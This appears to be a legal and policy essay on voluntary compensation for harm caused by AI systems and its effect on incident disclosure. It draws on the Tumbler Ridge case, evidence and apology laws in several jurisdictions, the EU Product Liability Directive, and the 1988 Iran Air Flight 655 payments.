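# Ex gratia compensation for AI-caused harm, and its effect on incident disclosure

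## What an ex gratia payment is and how it could affect disclosure

An ex gratia payment is money that someone gives to a person who has suffered harm, without accepting any legal duty to pay it. The Latin phrase means roughly "as a favour". Governments have made such payments after shooting down airliners and after mistakes by their own officials. Airlines, manufacturers and hospitals make them too. The firm that builds an AI system (the developer) or the firm or agency that uses it (the deployer) could do the same for people the system harms. Whether this would help safety depends partly on how it affects incident disclosure, which means telling victims, a regulator or the public that a system caused harm or nearly did. A developer that pays voluntarily might become more willing to talk about what went wrong, or it might be paying to keep the incident quiet.

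A recent Canadian case shows the difficulty. In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the town's secondary school. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, had banned the attacker's account the previous June but had not told the police. The attacker then opened a second account (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). On 24 April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in an open letter to the town, which the local paper printed (Tumbler RidgeLines, *OpenAI apologizes to Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). He wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Michigan Public, 2026). Families sued within days, alleging a failure to warn and a product defect, which in law means a lack of the safety people are entitled to expect. Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), mentions the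 apology in its public account of the suits.

Mediation followed but broke down. David Eby, the province's premier, said OpenAI had walked away from it and that this led to 30 new lawsuits by witnesses, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer said the company would keep engaging in good faith. No court has tested the claims.

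Suppose a company in this position wants to pay the families' medical and funeral bills at once. Its lawyers have seen how quickly the apology appeared in the other side's materials, and they would expect a payment to appear there too. They worry about an admission of liability, which is a statement or act that a court may treat as accepting legal responsibility. Because rules of evidence keep only some payments and apologies from judges and juries, a careful lawyer will often advise the client to wait.

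### What counts as ex gratia

Governments have defined ex gratia payments more carefully than companies have, because they have to account for the money. The New Zealand Ombudsman's *Ex Gratia payments* describes them as payments made out of goodwill or a sense of moral obligation, without recognising liability and often with an apology. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's stricter *Guide to Ex Gratia Payments and Honorariums* (2022) allows federal departments to make them only where the state has no liability at all, and says departments should be prudent because such payments "closely resemble gifts".

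In one of the guide's examples, an employee accidentally puts a pile of folders on a visiting consultant's eyeglasses and breaks them. The manager investigates and treats the request for new glasses as a claim, which rules out an ex gratia payment. Under Government of Canada guidance, managers must send claims to the department's lawyers once legal proceedings or more than $25,000 are involved.

The difference between the two countries matters a lot for AI. A developer whose product may be defective could probably not call its payment ex gratia under the Canadian rule, because it might be liable, but it could under the New Zealand definition, which only requires the payer to leave the question of liability open. The New Zealand definition is the workable one, because little is known about when a court would hold an AI developer liable. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a survey of dockets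 on an app maker's website, reports that no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026.

On either definition the recipient has no right to the money, and the payer decides whether to pay and how much. British officials have no statute to guide these decisions, and the staff guide *Financial redress for maladministration* calls them a matter of judgement. Governments do limit their own discretion. In Canada, a manager with delegated authority can approve up to $2,000, and the head of the department decides on anything larger. The most controversial payments, or those that set a precedent, may need approval from the Treasury Board or the cabinet. Canadian managers setting an amount should consider what comparable cases cost, what is fair, whether the recipient contributed to the loss and whether the recipient could get the money elsewhere, for example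 from an insurer. In South Australia, the responsible minister approves payments up to $10,000 and the Treasurer approves larger ones (Department of Treasury and Finance, 2026). A company has no such limits or criteria unless it sets its own. A recipient who thinks the payment is too small can refuse it and sue, or accept it and still sue if the payer has attached no conditions.

### Four neighbouring arrangements

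A settlement without admission is a contract in which the payer denies liability but pays to end a claim. The recipient gives a release, which is a promise to drop a lawsuit or not to file one, and often accepts a confidentiality clause that forbids disclosing the payment or the facts.

An advance payment is an early instalment on whatever the payer may turn out to owe. Airlines make advance payments after crashes so that families can meet immediate costs. If a court later awards damages, the airline subtracts what it has already paid, which is called an offset.

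A no-fault scheme is a fund that pays for a class of harm regardless of who was to blame. New Zealand has covered accidental injuries this way since 1974 and, in exchange, bars most suits for compensation over them.

A court awards compensation at the end of a lawsuit, usually only if it finds the defendant at fault. Under strict liability, the claimant doesn't have to prove fault but still has to prove something else, such as a defect in the product.

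| | Who decides | Whether fault is found | Whether the recipient can still sue | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex gratia payment | The payer alone | No | Yes, unless the payer obtains a release | What the payer chooses, or what public accounting rules require |
| Settlement without admission | Payer and claimant, by contract | No; the payer denies liability | No, because of the release | Any complaint already on file; often not the terms |
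| Advance payment | The payer, or a law that obliges it to pay early | No | Yes, with an offset | Usually little, until a trial or settlement |
| No-fault scheme | The fund's administrators, under rules fixed beforehand | No, only that the harm belongs to the class | Depends on the scheme; often not | The rules and totals, sometimes individual decisions |
| Court award | A judge or jury | Usually; under strict liability a defect can be enough | Not on the same claim, apart from appeals | The judgment and most of the evidence |

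Real payments do not always fit a single category. In July 1988 an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed everyone aboard. International lawyers quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Legal precedents exist for US compensating Iran Air victims* thought that the United States could pay the relatives without admitting liability, and the President offered ex gratia payments on humanitarian grounds. The State Department then asked where the money might come from. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Availability of the Judgment Fund for Settlements with Foreign Countries* (1989) answered that the government could use its standing fund for judgments and settlements, so long as the payments settled suits that other countries had brought or were about to bring. A footnote recommended that officials consider obtaining releases from the victims' families as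 well.

So the government planned to pay voluntarily but also to get something in return. The terms of an ex gratia payment therefore matter more than the label. If the family must sign a release giving up its right to sue, the payment is a settlement without admission of liability. Without a release, the family can keep the money and still sue, and the payer gains only goodwill.

### Three audiences

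Disclosure serves victims, regulators and the public, and a payment can lead to one of them being informed while the others are not. Victims want to know what happened to them and why. Regulators need enough technical detail about the cause to prevent a repeat, and they also need to hear about near misses. The public includes the next person at risk and other developers who may be about to make the same mistake.

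An offer of money gives the victim some information. In AI cases, it may be how a person who lost a benefit first learns that software made the decision. But the offer need not explain the error, and a recipient who signs a confidentiality clause agrees not to share what they learned.

According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016), Iran and the United States settled over Flight 655 for $131.8 million, stated to be ex gratia, including $61.8 million for the victims' heirs. The agreement that went to the International Court of Justice had one annex naming the beneficiaries and another on how to distribute the money. Neither annex seems to have become public. By contrast, Public Accounts of Canada's *Ex gratia payments* (2025) itemises every federal ex gratia payment of $100 or more, so any citizen can see that the state has paid.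 But these entries don't explain what caused the harm, so a safety engineer would learn little from them.

OpenAI disclosed different things to different audiences in the Tumbler Ridge case, so it is hard to call the company simply open or secretive about it. In its public letter of apology, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not called the police. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that the letter did not describe what the company would change, or acknowledge that employees had recommended reporting the account and been overruled. Niki Sharma, the provincial attorney general, told reporters in September that OpenAI had refused to give the province the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. Weichel adds that the contents of those conversations, including the chatbot's responses, have never been made public. The families have so far had to rely on their own lawyers.

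### Two hypotheses

People who think about how these payments affect disclosure tend to hold one of two views, which can be called the silence hypothesis and the candour hypothesis.

According to the silence hypothesis, payment prevents the lawsuit that would have exposed the facts. A harmed person usually needs money soon, and a developer can offer it long before a court would. In return, the developer asks for a release and perhaps a confidentiality clause. Even without conditions, a person who has received a fair sum has less reason to spend years in litigation. Without a lawsuit, no complaint goes on file, and nobody obtains the company's internal messages through discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over relevant documents. The regulator and the next victim therefore learn nothing. The developer also comes to expect that it can settle harm for a predictable sum and keep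 the facts secret.

According to the candour hypothesis, developers keep quiet about incidents because anything they disclose can become evidence against them and may prompt someone to sue. This can create a chilling effect, in which developers disclose less because disclosure has become riskier than silence. If a developer can compensate people without admitting liability, and those people are then less likely to sue, disclosure becomes less risky. The developer can then tell the victim what happened and report the incident to a regulator with less fear that the information will be used against it. This works only if fear of liability is what keeps developers quiet. A company that hides an incident to protect its reputation or its next funding round will keep hiding it after compensating the victim.

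Tumbler Ridge offers a little support to each hypothesis. The suits filed after the mediation failed contained new allegations, which OpenAI disputes, that officials responsible for public relations had overridden the safety team's advice to refer the account to the authorities (OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). If the mediation had ended in payments and releases, those plaintiffs would probably never have filed, and the allegations might not be on record. This comes close to what the silence hypothesis predicts. But The Next Web was reporting the employees' advice in April, before the families' lawyers went to court, so the story did not come out only through litigation. The complaints also give only the plaintiffs' version. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims on the ground that they belong in British Columbia, and it may be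 a long time before anybody testifies.

The order of events in April is some evidence for the candour hypothesis. OpenAI publicly acknowledged a failure, and the lawsuits were filed the following week. Another developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that apologising without offering compensation had hurt OpenAI and gained it little. But eight people had died, and the families would very likely have sued whatever Altman wrote. The refusal to hand over the chat records also looks like a chilling effect, since the province had announced in July that it was going to sue, but there are other possible explanations, including privacy law.

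One case cannot decide between the hypotheses, and neither can a fall in the number of lawsuits, because lawsuits would fall under either one. People sue less if the payer has bought their silence, or if someone has told them the truth and looked after them. To tell the hypotheses apart, researchers need to know what share of incidents get reported, and to whom. That requires someone to count incidents without relying on the developer to report them.

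Hospitals come closest to making such a count possible, because outside reviewers can search patient records for errors that staff never reported. Studies of hospitals that tell patients about errors and offer them money are therefore the best test of the candour hypothesis, together with experiments on how people respond to apologies. The findings apply imperfectly to AI, because a patient knows which hospital did the operation, whereas a person harmed by an AI system may not know that one was involved.

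The silence hypothesis rests more on case histories, which compare what came to light after states, airlines, car makers and chatbot companies paid with what came to light when a case went to trial. These histories are biased because the payments that bought silence most completely left nothing for historians to find, so the known cases tend to make secrecy look less effective than it is.

Legal texts bear on both hypotheses. Rules of evidence affect how risky it is for a developer to pay, and if developers must report incidents, a payment can conceal less. Economic models describe when a firm that can pay quietly will prefer to do so. These sources leave a gap around near misses, which have no victim and so lead to no payment. Yet near misses are often the least harmful way for a regulator to learn of a danger. Paying for harm could change how often developers report them only indirectly,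 through habits formed in handling incidents that did hurt someone.

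## How the law treats a payment made without admission

A lawyer may advise a developer to wait before paying an injured person because, at a later trial, that person may want to tell the jury about the payment, and jurors might take it as a sign of fault. American, English and Canadian courts all have rules against that inference, but the rules have gaps and may not cover a payment made early and out of kindness. They also protect payments better than explanations, which is a problem for anyone who wants developers to explain what went wrong.

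### The American rules

The Federal Rules of Evidence determine what a jury may hear in an American federal court. Three of the rules concern what a defendant does after an accident (GovInfo, 2023).

Under Rule 407, if a defendant takes a step after an injury that would have made it less likely, the plaintiff can't use that step to prove negligence, a defect in the product or the need for a warning. The drafters reasoned that a defendant might make a repair even after a pure accident, and that courts don't want to discourage people from making things safer. They quoted an English judge who in 1869 rejected the idea that people must have been foolish earlier just because they have since learned better. So if a developer retrains a chatbot after a death, the family can't use the retraining to prove that the chatbot was defective.

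The plaintiff may still bring up the repair for other purposes. In a 1961 case over a plane crash, an appeals court let the plaintiff present evidence that Boeing had later redesigned an alternator shaft, because the redesign showed that a safer part was feasible. Since 1997, Rule 407 has covered only changes made after the injury in the lawsuit. This limit matters for AI because developers often update their models. If a developer fixes a fault after one user is hurt, and the fix fails to protect a second user, the rule doesn't stop the second user from telling the jury about the fix. States have their own versions of the rule. California's covers negligence and culpable conduct but doesn't mention product defects, according to the 2009 printing on Justia, a legal publisher's site.

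Rule 408 bars both sides from using an offer, a payment or anything said in settlement negotiations to prove or disprove a disputed claim or its amount. When Congress considered the rules in the 1970s, the House wanted factual statements to remain admissible, partly because it is hard to tell when informal dealings end and negotiations begin. The Senate thought this would favour sophisticated parties, who know to phrase everything hypothetically, and Congress adopted its version. The rule doesn't cover documents that existed before the negotiations, so a developer can't make a chat log inadmissible by producing it at a settlement meeting.

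The protection applies only if the claim's validity or amount is in dispute. The drafters saw no reason to protect a debtor who admits owing the money but wants to pay less.

Rule 409 keeps payments of "medical, hospital, or similar expenses", and offers to pay them, from being used as evidence of liability. No dispute is required, according to the committee comment on Minnesota's version of the rule, published by the state's Revisor of Statutes. The federal drafters reasoned that such payments usually come from humane impulses and that using them as evidence would discourage people from helping. But the rule protects only the payment or the offer. If a company writes that it will pay the hospital bill because its safety filter failed, the jury may still hear the statement about the filter, even though the offer is excluded.

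Suppose a man follows a chatbot's bad advice about his medication and misses two months of work. Before he has complained to anyone, the developer pays his hospital bill and replaces his wages. Rule 409 covers the hospital bill. It probably doesn't cover the wages, which are hard to describe as an expense similar to medical care. Rule 408 doesn't cover them either, because there was no disputed claim when the developer paid. If he later sues, his lawyer can try to put the wage payment before the jury.

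The judge might still keep the payment out of evidence. Evidence has to be relevant, and under Rule 403 a judge can exclude it if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. The developer would argue that generosity proves very little. Still, a cautious lawyer won't want to depend on a judge's discretion, and the developer can easily avoid that by waiting for the man to make a claim, disputing it, and then paying. So the federal rules give a developer a reason to be slower and less friendly than it might like.

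Some states have closed this gap. Section 1152 of California's Evidence Code, published in Justia's *2025 California Code* (2025), bars using money given "from humanitarian motives" as proof of liability, whatever the money is for. A North Dakota statute bars the use of any voluntary partial payment of a claim as evidence of liability, and is broader than the state's version of Rule 409, as a note from the North Dakota Courts explains. But federal courts generally apply the federal rules even when the claim arises under state law, so the protection can depend on whether the plaintiff sues in state or federal court.

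### England and Wales

English courts have a counterpart to Rule 408 in without-prejudice privilege, a common-law rule that keeps out of evidence what the parties write or say in a genuine attempt to settle a dispute. Lawyers head their letters "without prejudice" to invoke it, but the heading isn't enough if there is no dispute. In *Bradford & Bingley v Rashid* (2006), the House of Lords, then the highest court, let a lender rely on letters sent for a borrower who acknowledged his debt and offered to pay part of it, because nobody disputed that he owed the money. An early goodwill payment therefore has much the same weakness in England as in an American federal court. A public letter of apology isn't an attempt to settle with anyone, so the privilege wouldn't cover that either.

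Section 2 of the Compensation Act 2006 partly addresses the problem by providing that an apology, or an offer of "treatment or other redress", does not "of itself" amount to an admission of negligence or breach of statutory duty. The section applies even if there is no dispute, and "other redress" looks broad enough to include lost wages. But the words "of itself" mean a judge can still consider the offer alongside other evidence. According to the explanatory notes to the *Compensation Act 2006* (2006), the government meant section 2 to reflect the existing law, so its main effect was to reassure people.

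Section 2 also names only two kinds of claim. The omission of vicarious liability, under which an employer answers for an employee's wrongdoing, has attracted attention because most child sexual abuse claims against institutions now rely on that doctrine. Section 2 also omits strict liability for defective products, so an AI developer that pays early can't use it against a claim that its product was unsafe.

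The Ministry of Justice's *Reforming the Law of Apologies in Civil Proceedings in England and Wales* (2025) summarises 36 responses to a consultation on changing the section. Lawyers for claimants reported that organisations remain reluctant to apologise for fear of weakening their defence. There was almost no data on whether the section had changed anyone's behaviour. Some respondents pointed out that liability insurance policies often contain a "non-admission" clause, and that an insurer may refuse to cover a customer who has admitted fault. For a small AI company, losing its insurance could do more harm than any court's treatment of its apology.

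The government decided to legislate. It promised to define an apology and to cover vicarious liability explicitly, but it doesn't intend the new law to apply to regulatory disputes or to some kinds of civil case. Bridges (2025) noted in *Legal spotlight* that criminal proceedings would be unaffected.

Scotland already has a stronger rule. Under the Apologies (Scotland) Act 2016, quoted in Library of Congress (2021), an apology made outside the proceedings isn't admissible as evidence of anything relevant to liability. One academic told the Ministry of Justice that this protection is narrower than it looks, because the Scottish definition of an apology excludes statements of fact and fault, which may be what a harmed person most wants to hear. Hong Kong protects an apology even if it admits fault and, in most cases, also protects the statements of fact in it, so of these laws it gives a developer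 the most room to explain itself.

### British Columbia

According to Kleefeld's *Promoting and Protecting Apologetic Discourse through Law* (2017), Massachusetts passed the first general law to encourage apologies for civil wrongs in 1986, and British Columbia passed a much broader one, the *Apology Act*, in 2006. The British Columbia act defines an apology as an expression of sympathy or regret or any other "words or actions indicating contrition or commiseration", whether or not they admit fault. Courts, tribunals and arbitrators can't take an apology into account in deciding fault or liability, and it doesn't count as an acknowledgement of liability under the province's limitation law. It also can't affect the apologiser's insurance cover, whatever the policy says, which removes the problem that worried the English respondents.

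The Act doesn't mention money, but a payment is an action, and one sent with a letter of sympathy probably indicates commiseration. A payment sent with a demand for a release looks more like a bargain, and a court might well treat it as one.

A factual statement that admits wrongdoing, such as a driver saying he had been drinking, can still be used in court, according to a law page on the UBC Wiki. The Act can help either side in a lawsuit. In *Vance v Cartwright*, as described by BC Injury Law, the plaintiff had apologised after a crash. The Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of the claim after finding that the trial judge had given the apology no weight.

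The following table applies these rules to things a developer might do before any dispute exists.

| | US federal court | California court | England (negligence claim) | British Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays hospital bills | Inadmissible to prove liability | Inadmissible to prove liability | Not an admission by itself | Probably inadmissible to prove fault |
| Replaces lost wages | No specific protection | Inadmissible if the motive was humanitarian | Not an admission by itself | Probably inadmissible to prove fault |
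| Apologises and admits fault | No specific protection | Sympathy protected, statement of fault not | Not an admission by itself, though an express admission of fault is riskier | Inadmissible to prove fault |
| Explains what the system did | Admissible | Admissible | Admissible | Probably admissible if separate from the apology |

The bottom row matters most for incident disclosure. None of these four places clearly protects a developer that volunteers a technical account of a failure before a claim exists.

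The legal treatment of OpenAI's apology to Tumbler Ridge could depend on where the claims are tried. A British Columbia court would probably not admit Altman's letter as evidence of fault. In a California state court, section 1160 of the Evidence Code protects "benevolent gestures" but not a statement of fault that accompanies them (FindLaw, *California Code, Evidence Code*), and saying sorry for not having alerted the police is arguably both. If OpenAI persuades the court that the claims belong in British Columbia, the jury may never see the letter. The families could still use other evidence to prove that the company didn't call the police.

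### Strict liability changes what is worth hiding

Most of these protections make sense mainly in negligence cases, where the plaintiff has to show that the defendant was careless and the evidence concerns what its staff knew and did. Under strict liability, the dispute is over whether the product was defective and whether the defect caused the harm. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove fault, so a developer that denies fault when it pays isn't contesting any part of the claim.

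Strict liability makes the technical part of an incident report more dangerous to the developer, because a good account of how the system behaved and why comes close to a statement about defect and causation. Other parts become less dangerous, because an internal email showing that an engineer saw the problem coming adds little to a claim that doesn't depend on fault. In practice, plaintiffs often allege both strict liability and fault, as the Tumbler Ridge families did, so the developer has to worry about the email as well.

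### The European Union's product liability law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), imposes strict liability on manufacturers of defective products and counts software as a product. Member states must bring their national laws into line by 9 December 2026, and the new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service from that date. The 1985 directive continues to govern anything released earlier. There will probably be disputes over whether a chatbot launched in 2025 and changed a great deal since then counts as a new product.

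The directive covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of non-professional data. It also covers the material losses that follow, so the man who missed two months of work because of an injury could claim his lost wages. It doesn't cover purely financial harm. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses the customer's money. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

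The directive keeps the usual test for a defect and also treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety the law requires. Courts consider foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning after release, and any recall or other safety intervention by a regulator or the manufacturer. A later, better version doesn't by itself make the earlier one defective. A European court may weigh a developer's decision to withdraw a dangerous model. This differs noticeably from the American approach to later repairs, and it gives the developer some reason to make changes quietly through updates.

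The directive's rules on evidence could do more for disclosure than any apology law. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to hand over relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes this if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the harm.

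A further presumption seems well suited to AI. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a claimant to prove a defect or its link to the harm, even after disclosure, the court must presume whichever is too hard to prove, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. Developers can rebut any of these presumptions, but a developer that can't explain why its model did something will find that difficult. Developers also lose a defence that other manufacturers have, which normally protects them from liability if the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The defence doesn't apply if the defect came from software or updates within the manufacturer's control, or from a failure to supply updates needed for safety.

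The directive leaves it to national law whether an early payment can count against the payer, but several of its provisions affect the decision to pay. An injured person has three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the harm, the defect and who is responsible. A developer that explains the failure to a victim therefore starts this period, while one that keeps quiet may face claims for longer, generally up to ten years after release. This gives developers a small incentive to disclose. Another provision allows a company that has compensated the victim to recover money from other firms liable for the same damage. A developer that paid while denying it owed anything may find it harder to recover money from, say, the firm that built a faulty component.

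The directive also prevents manufacturers from limiting or excluding their liability to the injured person by contract, so a clause in a chatbot's terms of service that waives injury claims will have no effect on claims under the directive. The text makes no exception for a release signed after the injury, but courts ordinarily distinguish settling an existing claim from waiving future ones, and they are unlikely to refuse to enforce every product liability settlement in Europe. A release that also covered future harm would be much more vulnerable to challenge.

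### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that the provider's fault had caused the harm. The Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its 2025 work programme because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", as reported in IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. It published the formal notice, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), that October.

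The withdrawal leaves national law to deal with people who suffer financial loss without injury, such as someone who loses savings because an AI agent made a bad trade. They have to prove fault or rely on a contract, without the help the proposal would have given them. Harm during testing may be another gap, since a manufacturer can avoid liability under the Product Liability Directive by showing that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) connects renewed interest in AI liability to recent incidents involving AI agents, some of which happened before commercial release.

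The European Parliament debated AI liability rules in October 2026. Socialist and Green members wanted the rules brought back, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak asked for an act that would cover testing and development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. A new proposal would take years to become law even if the Commission agreed to write one.

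### When a release binds

A developer that wants to be certain its payment settles the recipient's claims needs a release. A release is a contract, so ordinary contract rules apply. The recipient must have agreed to it and received something in exchange, and a court may set it aside if the payer obtained it by threats or lies. Its wording determines which claims it covers. Courts look closely at releases signed soon after a disaster by people who had no lawyer and didn't yet know how badly they were hurt.

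Lying is particularly risky for the payer. The American rule that keeps settlement talks out of evidence doesn't apply when they are used to show that one side made fraudulent statements to get the settlement. Suppose a developer tells a family that its system played no part in a death, buys a release on that basis, and is later found to have known this was false. The family can ask a court to cancel the release and can use what the developer said in the negotiations as evidence. So a developer that wants its releases to hold up in court has some reason to be honest with the people who sign them, though it can still ask them to keep what they learn confidential.

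A release binds only the people who give it. In a death case, the victim's estate and individual relatives may have separate claims, and one parent can't sign away the other's. Children can't bind themselves, and a parent's signature usually isn't enough to bind them. In England, under rule 21.10 of the Civil Procedure Rules, no settlement of a child's claim is valid without the court's approval. California also requires court approval, and in British Columbia the court or, for smaller sums, the Public Guardian and Trustee must approve. The reviewer needs some account of what happened to judge whether the amount is fair to the child. A chatbot company whose alleged victims include teenagers will therefore have to let at least one outsider see some of the facts.

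Legislators can require more than payment in return for a release of legal claims. Under the *NHS Redress Act 2006* (vLex), the British health secretary may set up a scheme in which a patient accepts compensation in exchange for giving up any right to sue. The Act pairs that offer with an explanation, an apology and a report on what will be done to prevent similar cases, so the patient still gets much of the information that a lawsuit might have produced.

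### Regulators, prosecutors and other victims

No payment or release binds a regulator. A developer that has settled with everyone it hurt still has whatever reporting duties the law imposes, and the agency can still investigate and impose penalties. In American criminal cases, prosecutors can also use statements a defendant made while negotiating with a regulator. In *United States v. Prewitt* (1994), an appeals court allowed them to use admissions from a civil securities case in a later prosecution for mail fraud. The offer or settlement itself remains inadmissible as proof of guilt. Prosecutors also cannot use statements from private settlement talks to prove the underlying claim, because the rule's drafters feared that people would otherwise refuse to admit fault even to resolve a private dispute.

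Other protections do not apply in a criminal case. Tennessee Courts' *Rule 409*, for example, protects payments of medical expenses in civil trials only. The federal rules do not protect a payment meant to buy off a witness or obstruct a criminal investigation. A developer that paid a family on condition that they not talk to the police would create evidence of a second offence.

A health insurer that has paid for a victim's treatment may also have a claim, because it often acquires the victim's right to recover the cost. The European directive expressly lets such insurers sue, so paying the family doesn't necessarily settle the insurer's claim.

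An AI developer's largest exposure is probably to the next victim, because the same model serves millions of people and may fail in the same way again. The second victim can't use the first payment to prove that the first claim was valid, but American courts allow evidence of an earlier settlement to show that a defendant knew about a danger. In *Spell v. McDaniel* (1987), a man who alleged that a police officer had used excessive force was allowed to tell the jury that the city had already settled another brutality claim, because the settlement showed that the city was on notice. A developer that pays one family and leaves the model unchanged could face the same argument from the next family. A confidentiality clause makes the second family less likely to learn of the payment, but if they do, they can also tell the jury that the developer kept a known danger quiet.

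## Payments by states after military mistakes

A company that pays without admitting liability is usually trying to stay out of court, but armed forces that kill the wrong people often cannot be held liable in court anyway. The American statutes under which the armed forces settle claims exclude claims arising from combat, as the U.S. Department of Justice noted when it advised on Iran Air Flight 655. Military mistakes are therefore a useful test of the candour hypothesis. If governments hide the facts even when they have little to fear from lawsuits, fear of liability can't be the main reason they keep quiet.

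The bias in case histories is especially strong for military payments. Few military cases have a public record full enough to trace events from the harm to the payment, and most of those became known because nobody could have hidden them. They show how governments behave once an incident is public, but provide little evidence on whether payment can keep an incident secret.

### Iran Air Flight 655

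On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser equipped with Aegis, the US Navy's most advanced radar and missile system, was firing on Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. During the fight, an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military also used. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history published by the Navy, describes what went wrong on board. An operator picked up a military identification signal, most likely from a fighter on the ground, and wrongly assigned it to the airliner. A sailor checked the timetable but overlooked the flight, which was 27 minutes late. The crew came to believe that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them, although their radar showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian signal. Captain Will Rogers fired two missiles, and all 290 people on the plane died.

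That afternoon Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that the plane had been outside the commercial air corridor and descending towards the ship at about 450 knots, and that the crew had received electronic signs of an F-14 (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Downs Iran Airliner; 290 Dead*, 1988). President Reagan called the shooting a "proper defensive action". The next day he reported to Congress that the ship had been in international waters. He promised a full investigation but added that "we regard this incident as closed" (Reiss Center on Law and Security, *Report 19880704A*).

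On the day the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a State Department official said the government would not decide on compensation until it had settled whether the ship fired in self-defence. Reagan offered compensation eight days later, while the investigation was still under way. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan OKs Payments to Iran Jet Victims' Kin* (1988) reports that the United States would pay the relatives of the dead, but would not pay Iran's government or compensate the state-owned airline for its aircraft. In the briefing announcing the offer, Reagan's spokesman, Marlin Fitzwater, said that it was voluntary and did not rest on any legal liability, and that Reagan still believed the ship's actions were justifiable.

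The White House set no amount. A State Department official mentioned precedents ranging from the $30,000 per victim that Israel paid after shooting down a Libyan airliner in 1973 to claims, reportedly of up to $1 million per victim, over Iraq's 1987 attack on the USS Stark. Several officials hoped that a fairly quick offer would improve America's image in Iran and the Muslim world.

In an ABC News-Washington Post poll, 61% of Americans opposed compensation, and Senator John McCain wanted to delay it until Iran helped to free American hostages in Lebanon. Tony Coelho, a senior House Democrat, raised an objection more relevant to disclosure. He called the plan premature because he wanted to know who was at fault before the government paid, and he wondered aloud whether there was a secret deal behind the hurry.

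#### What the first account got wrong

The official account soon came into doubt. Within days, a Pentagon spokesman revised the claim about the air corridor (Los Angeles Times' *Key Questions Remain as Iran Air Probe Nears End*). The day after Reagan's offer, officials speaking anonymously confirmed that two nearby frigates had reported the plane in level flight or climbing (Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending*). Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation, and someone leaked parts of his findings to reporters before his superiors had finished reviewing them (Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines*).

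On 19 August the Pentagon released a version of Fogarty's report and admitted that the crew had made several mistakes. Crowe told reporters that even together the mistakes did not "change the picture in a decisive way". Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci withdrew a proposed letter of censure against one officer, and the Navy disciplined nobody (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*). In his written endorsement, printed with the Defense Department's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Crowe argued that Iran bore principal responsibility because its gunboats had started the fight and Iran had let an airliner fly into it.

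For an engineer, the August release was fairly good disclosure, and another navy with similar equipment could have acted on it. Crowe listed the errors and admitted that investigators could not explain the one that puzzled him most, several operators' belief that the plane was descending. He recommended that Aegis display whether a contact was climbing or descending, and that designers put the vital data on one large screen so that a captain would not have to look back and forth.

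The released version did not mention where the ship had been. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, a critical reconstruction published about five years after the shooting, describes this omission in detail. In December 1988 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, reported that the Vincennes had been well inside Iran's territorial waters, based on navigation data from a team of US naval officers. The government had therefore given the correct position to a technical body within months, but left the American public with the wrong one.

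Crowe, by then retired, conceded the point before the House Armed Services Committee on 21 July 1992, shortly after a *Newsweek* cover story had accused the government of a cover-up. He also revealed that the Iranian gunboats had turned towards the Vincennes at 9:42. Rogers had received permission to fire on them a minute earlier, at 9:41.

| What officials first claimed | What the records showed | When officials conceded it publicly |
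|---|---|---|
| The target was an F-14 | It was an Airbus | The same day |
| It was outside the air corridor | It was inside, 3 or 4 miles from the centre line | In part within days, in full in August 1988 |
| It was descending, between 7,000 and 9,000 feet | It was climbing, at about 13,000 feet | August 1988 |
| It was sending a military signal | It was sending only a civilian one | August 1988 |
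| The Vincennes was in international waters | It was in Iranian waters | July 1992 |
| The gunboats closed in before the ship sought to fire | They turned towards it after Rogers had permission | July 1992 |

Nearly all the corrections relied on data that Aegis had recorded automatically, such as tapes showing that the plane was climbing when crew members remembered it diving.

#### Iran's lawsuit and the settlement

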